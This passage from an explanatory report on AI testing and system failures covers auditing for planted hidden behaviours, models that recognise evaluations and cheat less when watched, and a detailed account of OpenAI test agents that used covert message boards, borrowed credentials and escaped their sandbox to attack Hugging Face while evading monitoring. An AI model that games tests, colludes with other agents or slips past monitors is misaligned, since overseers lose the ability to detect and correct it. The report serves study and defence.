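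Tools that examined the model's internals helped less, and the benefit depended on how the researchers had trained the model. On the easiest models, they raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but on the hardest group they lowered it by 3.8 percentage points. Some individual results were much better. When one of the easier models had a bias against AI regulation, the agent found it in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting with the model, and in 14 of 16 with a tool that describes a model's internal numbers in words.

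All the white-box tools failed to reveal another behaviour, in which the model gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The agent uncovered it by having the model write the user's side of the conversation. The model invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the agent then tested how it treated people from different companies.

Some of these failures were due to the investigating agent. In some runs it had a tool for continuing raw text, but in two thirds of those runs it never used the tool. It ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that newer ones have long surpassed, so current investigators would probably do better. However, the agent was allowed ten guesses per attempt, which is generous, and Sheshadri and colleagues think that behaviour planted by brief extra training may be easier to find than behaviour that develops gradually.

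Lamerton and Roger tested a narrower hidden behaviour. They trained models of three sizes to encourage users towards extreme acts, including violence, that would benefit one particular politician. The models did this only with users who already held certain extreme views, in about 70% of those conversations. Five standard black-box techniques detected nothing unless the auditors knew which politician the model favoured, even when they were told which views triggered the behaviour. When they knew the politician's name, the best result on any model was 17%.

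Inspecting the training data worked better. An AI monitor rated random samples of 100 conversations and could pick out poisoned conversations even when they made up only about 3% of the data, or about three per sample, although it made more mistakes at that level. But if 250 of 100 million documents were poisoned, a sample of 100 would have only a 1 in 4,000 chance of including any of them, so the monitor would have to read nearly everything.

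### How much a clean test record proves

An organisation that cannot read a model and has no reason to suspect a particular secret usually tests the model on ordinary cases. A run of successes puts an easily calculated limit on how often the model fails.

Let p be the probability that the model fails on any one use. If the tests are independent, the chance that all n of them succeed is (1 − p)^n. The 95% limit is the value of p at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

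(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

An organisation that runs 10,000 tests without a failure can be 95% confident that the model fails in fewer than 3 out of 10,000 uses. A bank that used the model to check a million payments a day could still get up to 300 of them wrong every day. To be equally confident that the model fails less than once in a million uses, the bank would need to run about three million tests without a failure.

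The true rate may be far below the limit, or even zero. But the calculation holds only if the tests are run under the same conditions as real use and somebody recognises a failure when it happens. It leaves out failures that arise between the model and other systems. It also doesn't measure how bad a failure would be. Three hundred wrong commands to a chlorine pump could poison a town, which is far worse than the nuisance of three hundred delayed payments.

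Rare triggers are even harder to catch by testing. Suppose a model misbehaves on one input in a billion. In a million tests, the expected number of such inputs is 0.001, so there is about a 99.9% chance that the testers never see one. A service that handles ten billion inputs a year would receive about ten of them by chance. If somebody planted the trigger, they can send it whenever they like, however rare it is in ordinary use.

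The problem grows when tasks have many steps. If a conversation can go in ten directions at each of eight steps, it has 100 million possible paths, and 10,000 tests cover at most 0.01% of them. In November 2026, Anthropic argued that single-prompt tests may not reveal how models behave in real situations, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. The company called for tests that follow a conversation as it develops.

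Testers can find more failures by searching for them deliberately than by sampling at random. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes adversarial auditing, alongside fixed tests and monitoring during training and use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) explains that the auditors are AI agents with a large computing budget. The agents found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed checks that blocked their progress, and fabricated records without telling the user. Random tests might easily have missed these failures. Because the agents deliberately choose difficult cases, their results don't show how often the failures happen in ordinary use, and the 3/n formula doesn't apply.

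### A pass can go out of date

A test result applies to a particular model under particular conditions, and both can change. The water company may have tested its forecasts on five years of records and found them excellent. Then a developer builds a thousand houses, or a drought leads the council to ban garden hoses. The model hasn't changed, but the old records no longer resemble the days it has to forecast.

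The supplier may also replace the model, sometimes without any sign in the customer's records. The 10,000 clean tests were then run on a model the customer no longer uses. They are still some evidence about the new model if it resembles the old one, but the customer usually can't measure how similar the two are.

Consecutive versions of a model can behave very differently. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, compared Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 in a test environment where the model can cheat. Version 5.1 cheated in 57% of attempts and version 5.2 in 34%. Anyone who relied on the old figure would have greatly overestimated how often the new version cheated in this test, and the next version could cheat more.

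A customer can reduce the risk by asking the supplier to keep a version fixed and by repeating the tests whenever the version changes. But the same tests may become less reliable for newer models. Infobae reports OpenAI's warning that a test environment which seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

### Systems that behave differently when tested

Volkswagen's diesel cars show how badly testing can fail when a system detects a test. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University fitted two models with portable measuring equipment and drove them on ordinary roads. The Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, and the Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had met the limit in the laboratory. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency explained that the cars' software detected a test from the position of the steering wheel,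 the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running.

More laboratory tests would not have helped. The 3/n formula applies only when tests resemble real use, and Volkswagen's software made the cars behave differently in the laboratory. Ten thousand clean tests would have shown only that the cars rarely exceeded the limit there.

Volkswagen's engineers had to write that software, but an AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. According to Infobae, OpenAI finds that each generation is better at noticing inconsistent replies from tools, made-up data, or obstacles that look designed to provoke a particular response. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports more generally that, in the UK AI Security Institute's tests of unreleased models, many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI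 agents are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

One would expect a model that recognises a test to behave better in it, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests. In peralice's experiment, adding a line to the instructions stating that the environment measured agents' behaviour cut Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but barely changed Fable 5.1's, which went from 57% to 53%. Peralice spent a couple of days on the work and calls it very tentative.

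Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI found the opposite pattern in a study published on 3 November 2026, which Infobae describes. They tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with how the same models behaved in similar situations from real programming work. The models wrote in their reasoning that somebody might be evaluating them in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of cases in real use. Yet all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

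The explanation seems to be what the models thought the test was for. When they correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings, they succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% when they inferred that it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material. Ignoring a warning looks like the right answer if the test is about resisting such instructions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match tests to real cases only approximately. Even so, the study suggests that evaluators cannot correct for test recognition by assuming that real behaviour is worse.

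Anthropic looks inside the model for signs that it recognises a test, since a model may not say that it suspects one. cheema (2026) discusses the results for Claude Mythos 5.2 in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Internal readings linked awareness of a test to a specific choice by the model in 43% of the audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction, so a reader cannot tell how far to discount the audit.

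Asking a model what it would do cannot replace testing it. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's software during a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often attacked even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. It also often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The researchers therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model thought the situation was not real.

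The researchers in West Virginia caught Volkswagen by measuring its cars on the road. The nearest equivalent for AI is to study records of real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. Such records show how a model behaves when it has little reason to suspect a test, but they exist only after people have started to depend on it. A developer can try to get the evidence earlier by replaying old conversations to a new model and simulating its tools' replies. OpenAI warns that a model may notice inconsistencies in the simulated replies and change its behaviour in these replays too.

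## How connected systems fail in ways no single part shows

Testing a model on its own can miss faults in how it connects to other systems. Suppose a water company's forecasting model has always predicted demand for one day, and an update makes it predict demand for a week. The agent that orders chlorine still treats the number as a daily figure, so it buys about seven times as much as needed. Separate tests would show that the model's forecasts are accurate and that the agent orders the right amount for the number it receives, so neither test would reveal the mismatch between them.

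### Complexity and coupling

The sociologist Charles Perrow began studying failures of this kind in 1979, when he wrote a paper about that year's reactor accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania. In his book *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that two properties together make accidents inevitable in some systems. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) define both in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. Interactive complexity is the potential for parts to affect one another in ways that nobody planned or expected, and that operators either cannot see or cannot immediately understand. Coupling is the degree to which a change in one part quickly affects others.

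The water company's system is loosely coupled if a manager approves each chlorine order and the treatment plant keeps a month's supply, because someone has time to notice a strange order. It is tightly coupled if the forecast directly controls the pumps that add chlorine to the water. When a complex system is also tightly coupled, people have little time to work out a failure that is already hard to understand.

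Perrow (2012) explained in *Getting to Catastrophe* that an accident counts as a "normal accident" only if everyone involved tried very hard to be safe, but two or more failures still interacted unexpectedly and set off a cascade. He did not count the nuclear disasters at Chernobyl and Fukushima. Fukushima's operator, for example, admitted that it had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. Better management can prevent an accident like that, but preventing a normal accident requires a different design. Perrow recommended dividing systems into modules so that a failure in one does not spread to the rest. If a system could cause a catastrophe and engineers could not divide it up, he thought society should abandon it.

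Other researchers replied that some organisations run hazardous systems with very few accidents. They called these high-reliability organisations and studied air traffic control, firefighting teams, two aircraft carriers and the management of a power grid. They attributed the good records to leaders who made safety a goal alongside performance, a culture of reliability, learning from near misses, and redundancy (having backups).

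Dulac and colleagues criticise both sides. They argue that the high-reliability researchers chose systems that are neither very complex nor tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers, for example, divide the sky into sectors, limit handovers between them and keep aircraft far apart, so they have time to correct mistakes. The researchers themselves wrote that people in these organisations know almost everything technical about their work. The researchers' examples therefore support Perrow more than they contradict him.

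But Dulac and colleagues also find Perrow too pessimistic, because he considered only one safety measure, redundancy. Backups do add parts that can fail. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium added as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Engineers can instead remove a hazard, simplify the design or loosen the coupling. They can also protect people without predicting every cause of an accident, for example by putting lifeboats on a ship.

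The high-reliability approach is hard to apply to trained models because nobody has nearly complete technical knowledge of them. The engineering advice is easier to follow. For example, a water company can limit the size of chlorine orders without understanding how its model forecasts.

### Hidden technical debt

An organisation has to identify the connections between its systems before it can loosen them. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), by a group of Google engineers, explains why they are difficult to identify. Technical debt is the future maintenance work that programmers take on when they build something quickly. The paper argues that systems that learn from data build up an extra kind, which is hard to detect because it lies in the links between systems, not in the code of any one of them.

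One cause of these failures is entanglement. A model learns to use its inputs in combination, so changing one can alter the effect of the rest. "Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" sums this up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Even a repair can do harm. Suppose a flow meter has always read 10% too low, and the forecasting model has learned to compensate by dividing its readings by 0.9. When a technician fixes the meter, the model still divides by 0.9, and its forecasts become about 11% too high.

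A second cause is undeclared consumers, Sculley and colleagues' term for systems that use a model's output without the model owners' knowledge. The water company's billing department might find the demand forecasts in a shared folder and use them to estimate bills. The forecasting team could then disrupt billing by improving its model. Programmers have tools that trace dependencies between pieces of code, but in 2015 similar tools for data were far less common. An inventory could list both the forecasting model and the billing program without showing that the billing program uses the model's forecasts.

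Feedback loops are a third way connected systems fail. A lender's model may affect its own future training data, because the lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. A loop is harder to find when it runs between two systems that affect each other only through the outside world. Sculley and colleagues give the example of two investment companies with separate models for predicting share prices. A bug in one company's model changes what that company buys, which may change how the other company's model behaves.

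The paper draws on the engineers' experience and does not measure how often any of these problems occurs. But some loops leave public evidence.

### Two pricing programs on Amazon

In 2011 a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's lab looked on Amazon for *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book about developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of two new copies cost $1,730,045.91. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* describes how Eisen worked out what was happening by watching the prices change.

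About once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Hours later, bordeebook set its own at 1.270589 times profnath's new price. Undercutting a rival slightly is an ordinary way to attract buyers. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own the book and charged more because it would have to buy profnath's copy to fill an order.

Each rule is harmless against a rival whose price stays at $100. The first seller would charge $99.83 and the second $127.06, and neither price would move again. When the two rules respond to each other, a full round multiplies both prices by

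0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684

After n rounds, a price that started at P is P × 1.2684^n, so it doubles in less than three rounds. If we start from profnath's $1,730,045.91 and apply the two rules in turn, bordeebook's third price is $3,536,674, less than two dollars below the $3,536,675.57 that Eisen saw. Eight more rounds bring the price to about $23.7 million, the peak it reached on 18 April.

Prices rise without limit if the product of the two multipliers is more than 1, and fall towards zero if it is less than 1. If both sellers had used profnath's rule, the product would have been about 0.9966, and the price would have halved about every 204 rounds. Someone who examined only profnath's program could not have predicted whether its price would rise, fall or stay the same.

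On 19 April profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97. The prices had been on a public web page throughout, so the sellers could have noticed the problem by checking it. A maximum price in either program would also have stopped the rise, even if nobody had understood the loop.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

A stock exchange carries out an order as soon as it finds a match, even if faulty software sent it. Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million in 2012 because of old software on one of its servers. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), traces the failure. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

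The fault was in a router, a program that split each customer's order into smaller orders and sent them to exchanges. It developed over nine years:

- In 2003 Knight stopped using a function of the router called Power Peg, but left the code on its servers.
- In 2005 Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg when a customer's order was complete. Nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked without it.
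- On 27 July 2012 Knight began installing new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The new code reused the flag, or software switch, that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and no second technician checked the work.
- From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.
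- The market opened at 9:30 a.m. Seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer had a working counter.

Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but did not pass this information to the router. Senior staff saw a large holding build up in an internal account. The account had a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to any control that could stop the orders. The account also collected trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where these trades came from.

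Knight's technicians then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Those servers also still had Power Peg, and incoming orders now switched it on there.

In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it would have to buy back. It lost about $10 million a minute. The trading also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading.

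The router was conventional software, and engineers could read every line of it. The unused code, the missing counter, the reused flag and the neglected server did no damage until they combined. That looks like Perrow's interactive complexity, and the speed of the losses shows tight coupling. But the failure was not a normal accident by his strict definition, because simple precautions were missing. The SEC found that either a second check of the installation or a procedure for acting on the emails could have prevented it.

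Knight had also reviewed its safeguards in 2011, but it mainly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended. It did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

### Explaining the Flash Crash

Knight's staff had to search only their own systems, but the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 involved many firms. US share prices collapsed and recovered within about 36 minutes. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces a summary of the findings by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator.

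At 2:32 p.m., when investors were already nervous about European debt, a mutual fund group began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. E-Minis are futures whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The group's program was set to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, who use fast computers to buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began trading them among themselves. In one 14-second period, they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

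This trading counted towards the volume that the fund group's program was following. For every 1,000 contracts that the fast traders traded among themselves in one minute, the program's target for the next minute rose by about 90. It therefore sold faster as genuine buyers became scarcer. The whole sale took 20 minutes. In an earlier, similar sale, the group had combined manual trading with programs that considered price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours.

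The price of the E-Mini fell more than 5% in four and a half minutes. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading for five seconds, after which the price steadied and began to recover.

A second crisis affected individual shares. Many firms had set their own programs to stop trading if prices moved too far. This was sensible for each firm, but so many stopped trading at once that some shares had almost no buyers. Some trades went through at one cent a share and others at $100,000. The exchanges and the brokers' regulator later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

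According to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, regulators released preliminary findings 12 days after the crash of 6 May 2010 and final findings on 30 September, nearly five months after it. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) used trading records that identified every account and concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by buying or selling ahead of slower traders. They could not directly estimate what this cost others, because the CFTC had cut off academic access to the data after they published their first results.

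In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, the CFTC added another possible cause. Its complaint accused Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, of using a program to place large sell orders that he mostly cancelled before anyone could accept them. It alleged that the program ran for more than two hours just before the crash, put almost $200 million of selling pressure on the market, and contributed to the conditions that led to the crash. The regulators' 2010 summary had not mentioned such orders. Sarao later admitted making at least $12.8 million from his scheme, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*.

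Some of that delay came from building a legal case, and investigators understood much of the mechanism within five months. But they had unusually complete records that timed every trade to the second. A hospital or water company whose systems interact badly may have no comparable records. The crash also shows that a failure can be stopped before it is understood, since the five-second pause worked long before anyone knew what had gone wrong.

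### Many institutions relying on one model

The firms that stopped trading during the crash had separate programs that reacted in similar ways. Institutions that use the same model can make the same mistakes even if their systems never exchange data. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises a 2021 analysis by Kleinberg and Raghavan. They showed that a shared scoring rule may look like the best choice to each institution and still leave society worse off than independent, less consistent judgements would.

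Suppose ten lenders each wrongly refuse 5% of reliable borrowers. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten refuse the same reliable borrower is 0.05^10, or about 1 in 10 trillion. If all ten use the same model and the same data, the chance is 1 in 20. Each lender's error rate is 5% in both cases, so none could detect the difference by auditing its own decisions.

Using models from different companies does less to avoid shared errors than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more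 errors, but so did the more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo (2026) objects that any measure of excessive agreement depends on what the researcher expects from independent models, and on which models and questions the study includes. For example, one wrong answer may be more plausible than the others. If two independent models chose the three wrong answers 60%, 20% and 20% of the time, they would agree on 44% of the questions they both got wrong, compared with 33% if they guessed at random. This makes random guessing a weaker basis for comparison, but the overlap still affects a borrower whom ten lenders have refused, whatever its cause.

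Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market with real CVs and job descriptions. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If 20 firms had picked applicants at random instead, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% received none.

Not all of those rejections were mistakes. Firms that judged every applicant perfectly would all interview the same quarter of applicants, and the other 75% would get no interviews. The firms in the simulation were also filling the same job, which makes agreement more likely than in a real market. The paper cites Peng and Garg's argument that monoculture can benefit applicants on average, because about the same number find work and those with several offers can choose between them.

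Shared errors also weaken the common safeguard of having one model check another. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given. The effect was often stronger for models from the same company as the judge.

Better models can make a combined system worse, as Sculley and colleagues had warned. Suppose three models vote on each decision, and each is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is then wrong 2.8% of the time. If a company replaces them with three models that are each wrong only 6% of the time, but always on the same cases, the majority is wrong 6% of the time, more than twice as often as before.

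### Experiments with interacting AI agents

AI agents can pass mistakes to one another directly, in messages and instructions. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which Cemri and colleagues collected more than 1,600 records of agents working in teams, using seven software frameworks. They identified 14 types of failure in three groups: poor design of the overall system, misunderstandings or conflicting goals between agents, and inadequate checking of results. They concluded that more capable models alone would not eliminate all of them.

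*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites an experiment by Barrak in which one agent made a plan, a second carried it out and a third criticised the result. A flawed plan was the best single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier mistakes. Small error rates add up when mistakes go uncorrected, so if each of ten agents in a chain does its part correctly 98% of the time, the final result is right only about 82% of the time.

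*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also points out that more reliable agents have fewer errors to pass on, which is compatible with Cemri's conclusion. Today's models are much better than those of early 2025, so they should start fewer of these chains of errors. But a more capable agent still cannot check a fact that the previous agent left out.

Agreement between agents can also be misleading. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes how agents without an outside check can reinforce an error they share and become more confident in it. A manager who sees that five agents have approved a payment may think it was checked five times, when four of the agents relied on the first one's answer.

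*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested whether such failures come from the interaction between agents. The study ran 15 simulated scenarios several times each. Between runs, the researchers kept the agents' roles, instructions and goals the same and changed only how the agents interacted, such as who could communicate with whom or which agent appeared to have authority. The failures included agents competing for too large a share of resources and messages whose meaning drifted as agents passed them along.

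*EAIR* (2026), a study of agents in businesses, reports that the risks in those 15 scenarios occurred with some regularity and that existing safeguards on individual agents did not prevent them. Because the scenarios were simulations designed to bring out particular failures, their failure rates cannot be applied to real companies. *EAIR* itself examines whether a company's rules are still followed after agents hand over, approve, record or delegate work. For example, a manager might approve a chlorine order on condition that the supplier delivers it in two parts. If the first agent records only "approved", the next can follow its instructions exactly and still have more chlorine delivered at once than the works can safely store.

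## How AI agents can work unnoticed inside a network

Suppose a water company uses an AI agent to order chlorine, and the agent begins copying customer records to an outside website. It logs in with the account the company gave it, opens files it has permission to read, and sends the data over the same connection it uses for orders. A security analyst could check any one of these actions and find nothing wrong.

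Security software looks for intruders in two main ways. It compares programs and connections with lists of known threats, which doesn't help here because the agent runs no malicious program. It also looks for departures from normal activity, called anomaly detection. This works well for a billing program that does the same thing every night, but companies use agents for jobs whose steps nobody has written out in advance. An agent doing its proper work may open folders it has never used before, try commands that fail, and work at three in the morning.

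In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents exploited security flaws, but much of their activity looked ordinary. They first exchanged messages by leaving files in an internal service that supplies software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, this required no security flaw because the company had given them a login for the service. At Hugging Face, they used real users' credentials that anyone could find on the internet. They also sent instructions through ordinary public web services, according to Hugging Face's own timeline, which is quoted in skybrian's web forum post *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

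The agents also worked in very small steps. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 separate actions from 9 to 13 July, according to a passage reproduced in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* counts 7,677 actions on 11 July, the busiest day, which is an average of one every 11 seconds. Fortune (2026) reported that most of the 17,600 actions failed. An analyst who came across one would probably have seen a rejected request, which busy networks produce all day. There was also little damage to notice. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune that whenever a cloud command could have destroyed something, the agent ran it in a mode that only simulates the result.

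### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that should have kept it away from the internet and from other agents. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those may be impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, and 93% of the tasks they discussed with one another were among those 198.

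The messages had started two months earlier, on 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note in the package service asking whether any other agent had a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became an improvised message board.

OpenAI later invited three outside researchers to investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so most never used the board.

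Several people saw signs of trouble before OpenAI understood what was happening.

| Date in 2026 | Sign | Who saw it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent used the message board, and agents reached the internet against the rules | A team inside OpenAI | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board |
| From 2 June | Strange posts appeared on a German programming wiki | The wiki's moderator | The moderator deleted them as spam |
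| 27 June | Something was scanning OpenAI's internal research network | On-call staff, after an automatic alert | They traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, and let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | The package service failed, and responders found an administrator account that nobody had authorised | OpenAI's incident responders | They rebuilt the service, and testing resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | An intruder moved through Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face | It shut the intruder out and announced the attack on 16 July |
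| 19 July | Accounts linked to the package service behaved unusually | OpenAI's security staff, after an automatic alert | They began to stop the tests about five and a half hours later |

According to Business Today's *Thousands of OpenAI agents made 15,000 edits on German programming wiki*, OpenAI agents used the wiki as another message board. About half signed with names that suggested a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". The wiki's moderator, who had no way of knowing how much the posts mattered, spent at least a few minutes every evening for six weeks deleting pages by hand. At one point the agents created about 400 pages a day while the moderator deleted about 100.

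OpenAI's on-call staff found the message board on 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion at Hugging Face began, and could have stopped the test then. A detection delay ends when somebody able to act discovers the activity, so OpenAI's ended that day, before the alert of 19 July. The alert came 68 days after the first message, 11 days after the agents regained internet access on 8 July, and 8 days after the intrusion began. During the 22 days between the discovery and the alert, OpenAI's main problem was that nobody who knew about the activity understood what it meant.

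Even the last alert did not point to Hugging Face. On 17 July OpenAI had asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later it asked Hugging Face to cancel credentials that OpenAI's investigators had found among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because its attacker had used them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as the moment OpenAI realised it was responsible.

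### Why the early signs stayed separate

One team saw the message board in late May and other staff traced it in June, but the leaders of the July response were missing information that both groups had. The leaders were dealing with a broken service and a security flaw, and they fixed both. The rebuild also happened to delete the messages, but agents set up a new board within three days.

The signs also had an innocent explanation. Scanning a network usually suggests hacking, but ExploitGym measures hacking, so staff who traced the scanning to the test probably thought they had explained it. Any company that uses agents to check its own security would face the same difficulty, because authorised security testing looks like an attack.

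OpenAI also often runs several tests at once, which produce so much data that employees sometimes struggle to keep up, according to four people Reuters interviewed for The Straits Times' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. OpenAI said the story contained several inaccuracies but did not identify them.

OpenAI already had AI monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it did not run them on these tests. An employee quoted in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) said that models under evaluation ran on a separate system with no monitoring by default. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times story carried by DT Next, reports that two employees had warned executives months earlier that monitoring during tests was inadequate.

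OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI had since improved the monitors' ability to recognise the kinds of behaviour that occurred in this incident, an advantage no monitor would have had in early July. Still, the agents wrote about their plans very openly, so a less well-prepared monitor might have caught some of their activity.

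Other developers have discovered such activity by chance. Booth reports that Anthropic learned of unauthorised access by its model Mythos when the model emailed a researcher who was having lunch in a park.

### How Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face found the intrusion within days, although it had no warning and no access to the agents' reasoning. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company uses a language model to separate real signals from daily noise in its security alerts. The company noticed the attack because several signals fitted together, though no single alert revealed it.

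Hugging Face then used AI agents to go through the record of more than 17,000 actions, work out the order of events and list the credentials involved. This took hours instead of the days the company would normally have expected. Its first attempt had failed because commercial AI services refused to process the attack commands, since their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights are public, and ran it on its own computers. It now advises other organisations to have such a model ready. Hugging Face's business is hosting open models, so it has an interest in giving that advice, but any victim could face the same refusals.

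Most of the activity happened on a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches staff within minutes on any day, which suggests that the response in July was slower.

### Whether the agents were "rogue"

Many news outlets reported that OpenAI's models had gone rogue. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, objected to the word "rogue" the day after OpenAI admitted its part. Common Dreams quotes her argument that people who use it confuse autonomy with "faulty reward functions" (a reward function is the rule that scores a model's behaviour during training). In her view, the agents were using access OpenAI had given them to do a task it had set.

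Khlaaf also told Booth that sandboxes are "notoriously insecure", and that this one was never truly sealed because the agents could reach the package service. She used to audit high-risk systems such as those in nuclear power plants, which operators often physically disconnect from the internet. Calling the agents "rogue" can make OpenAI's choice of a weaker barrier seem less important than it was.

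Nobody asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI describes "dangerous actions that no human directed". Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy, pointed out that no malicious person was using the AI, and that "the AI itself was the attacker".

Evidence from August, a month after Khlaaf's comment, strengthens that case. Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their task. One agent wrote in its reasoning, which OpenAI published, that it should not harm real infrastructure, but it went ahead after another agent posted "GO". Some agents refused to take part. Faulty rewards can explain why the agents tried to cheat, but the agents also had enough information to recognise that this way of cheating was not allowed.

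The agents can therefore fairly be called "rogue" in the sense that they broke limits their operator had set, but the word is misleading if it suggests that they had given up the test for some purpose of their own, let alone tried to seize power. Most of the attack grew out of attempts to fool the program they believed would mark their answers. The attack didn't help them, because OpenAI's version of that program lacked the check they were trying to defeat.

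### An agent with a criminal in charge

When Hugging Face first announced the attack, it reported it to the police but could not say who was behind it or which model the attacker had used. A company that finds an AI agent in its network may be unable to tell whether the agent is a developer's failed experiment or part of a crime.

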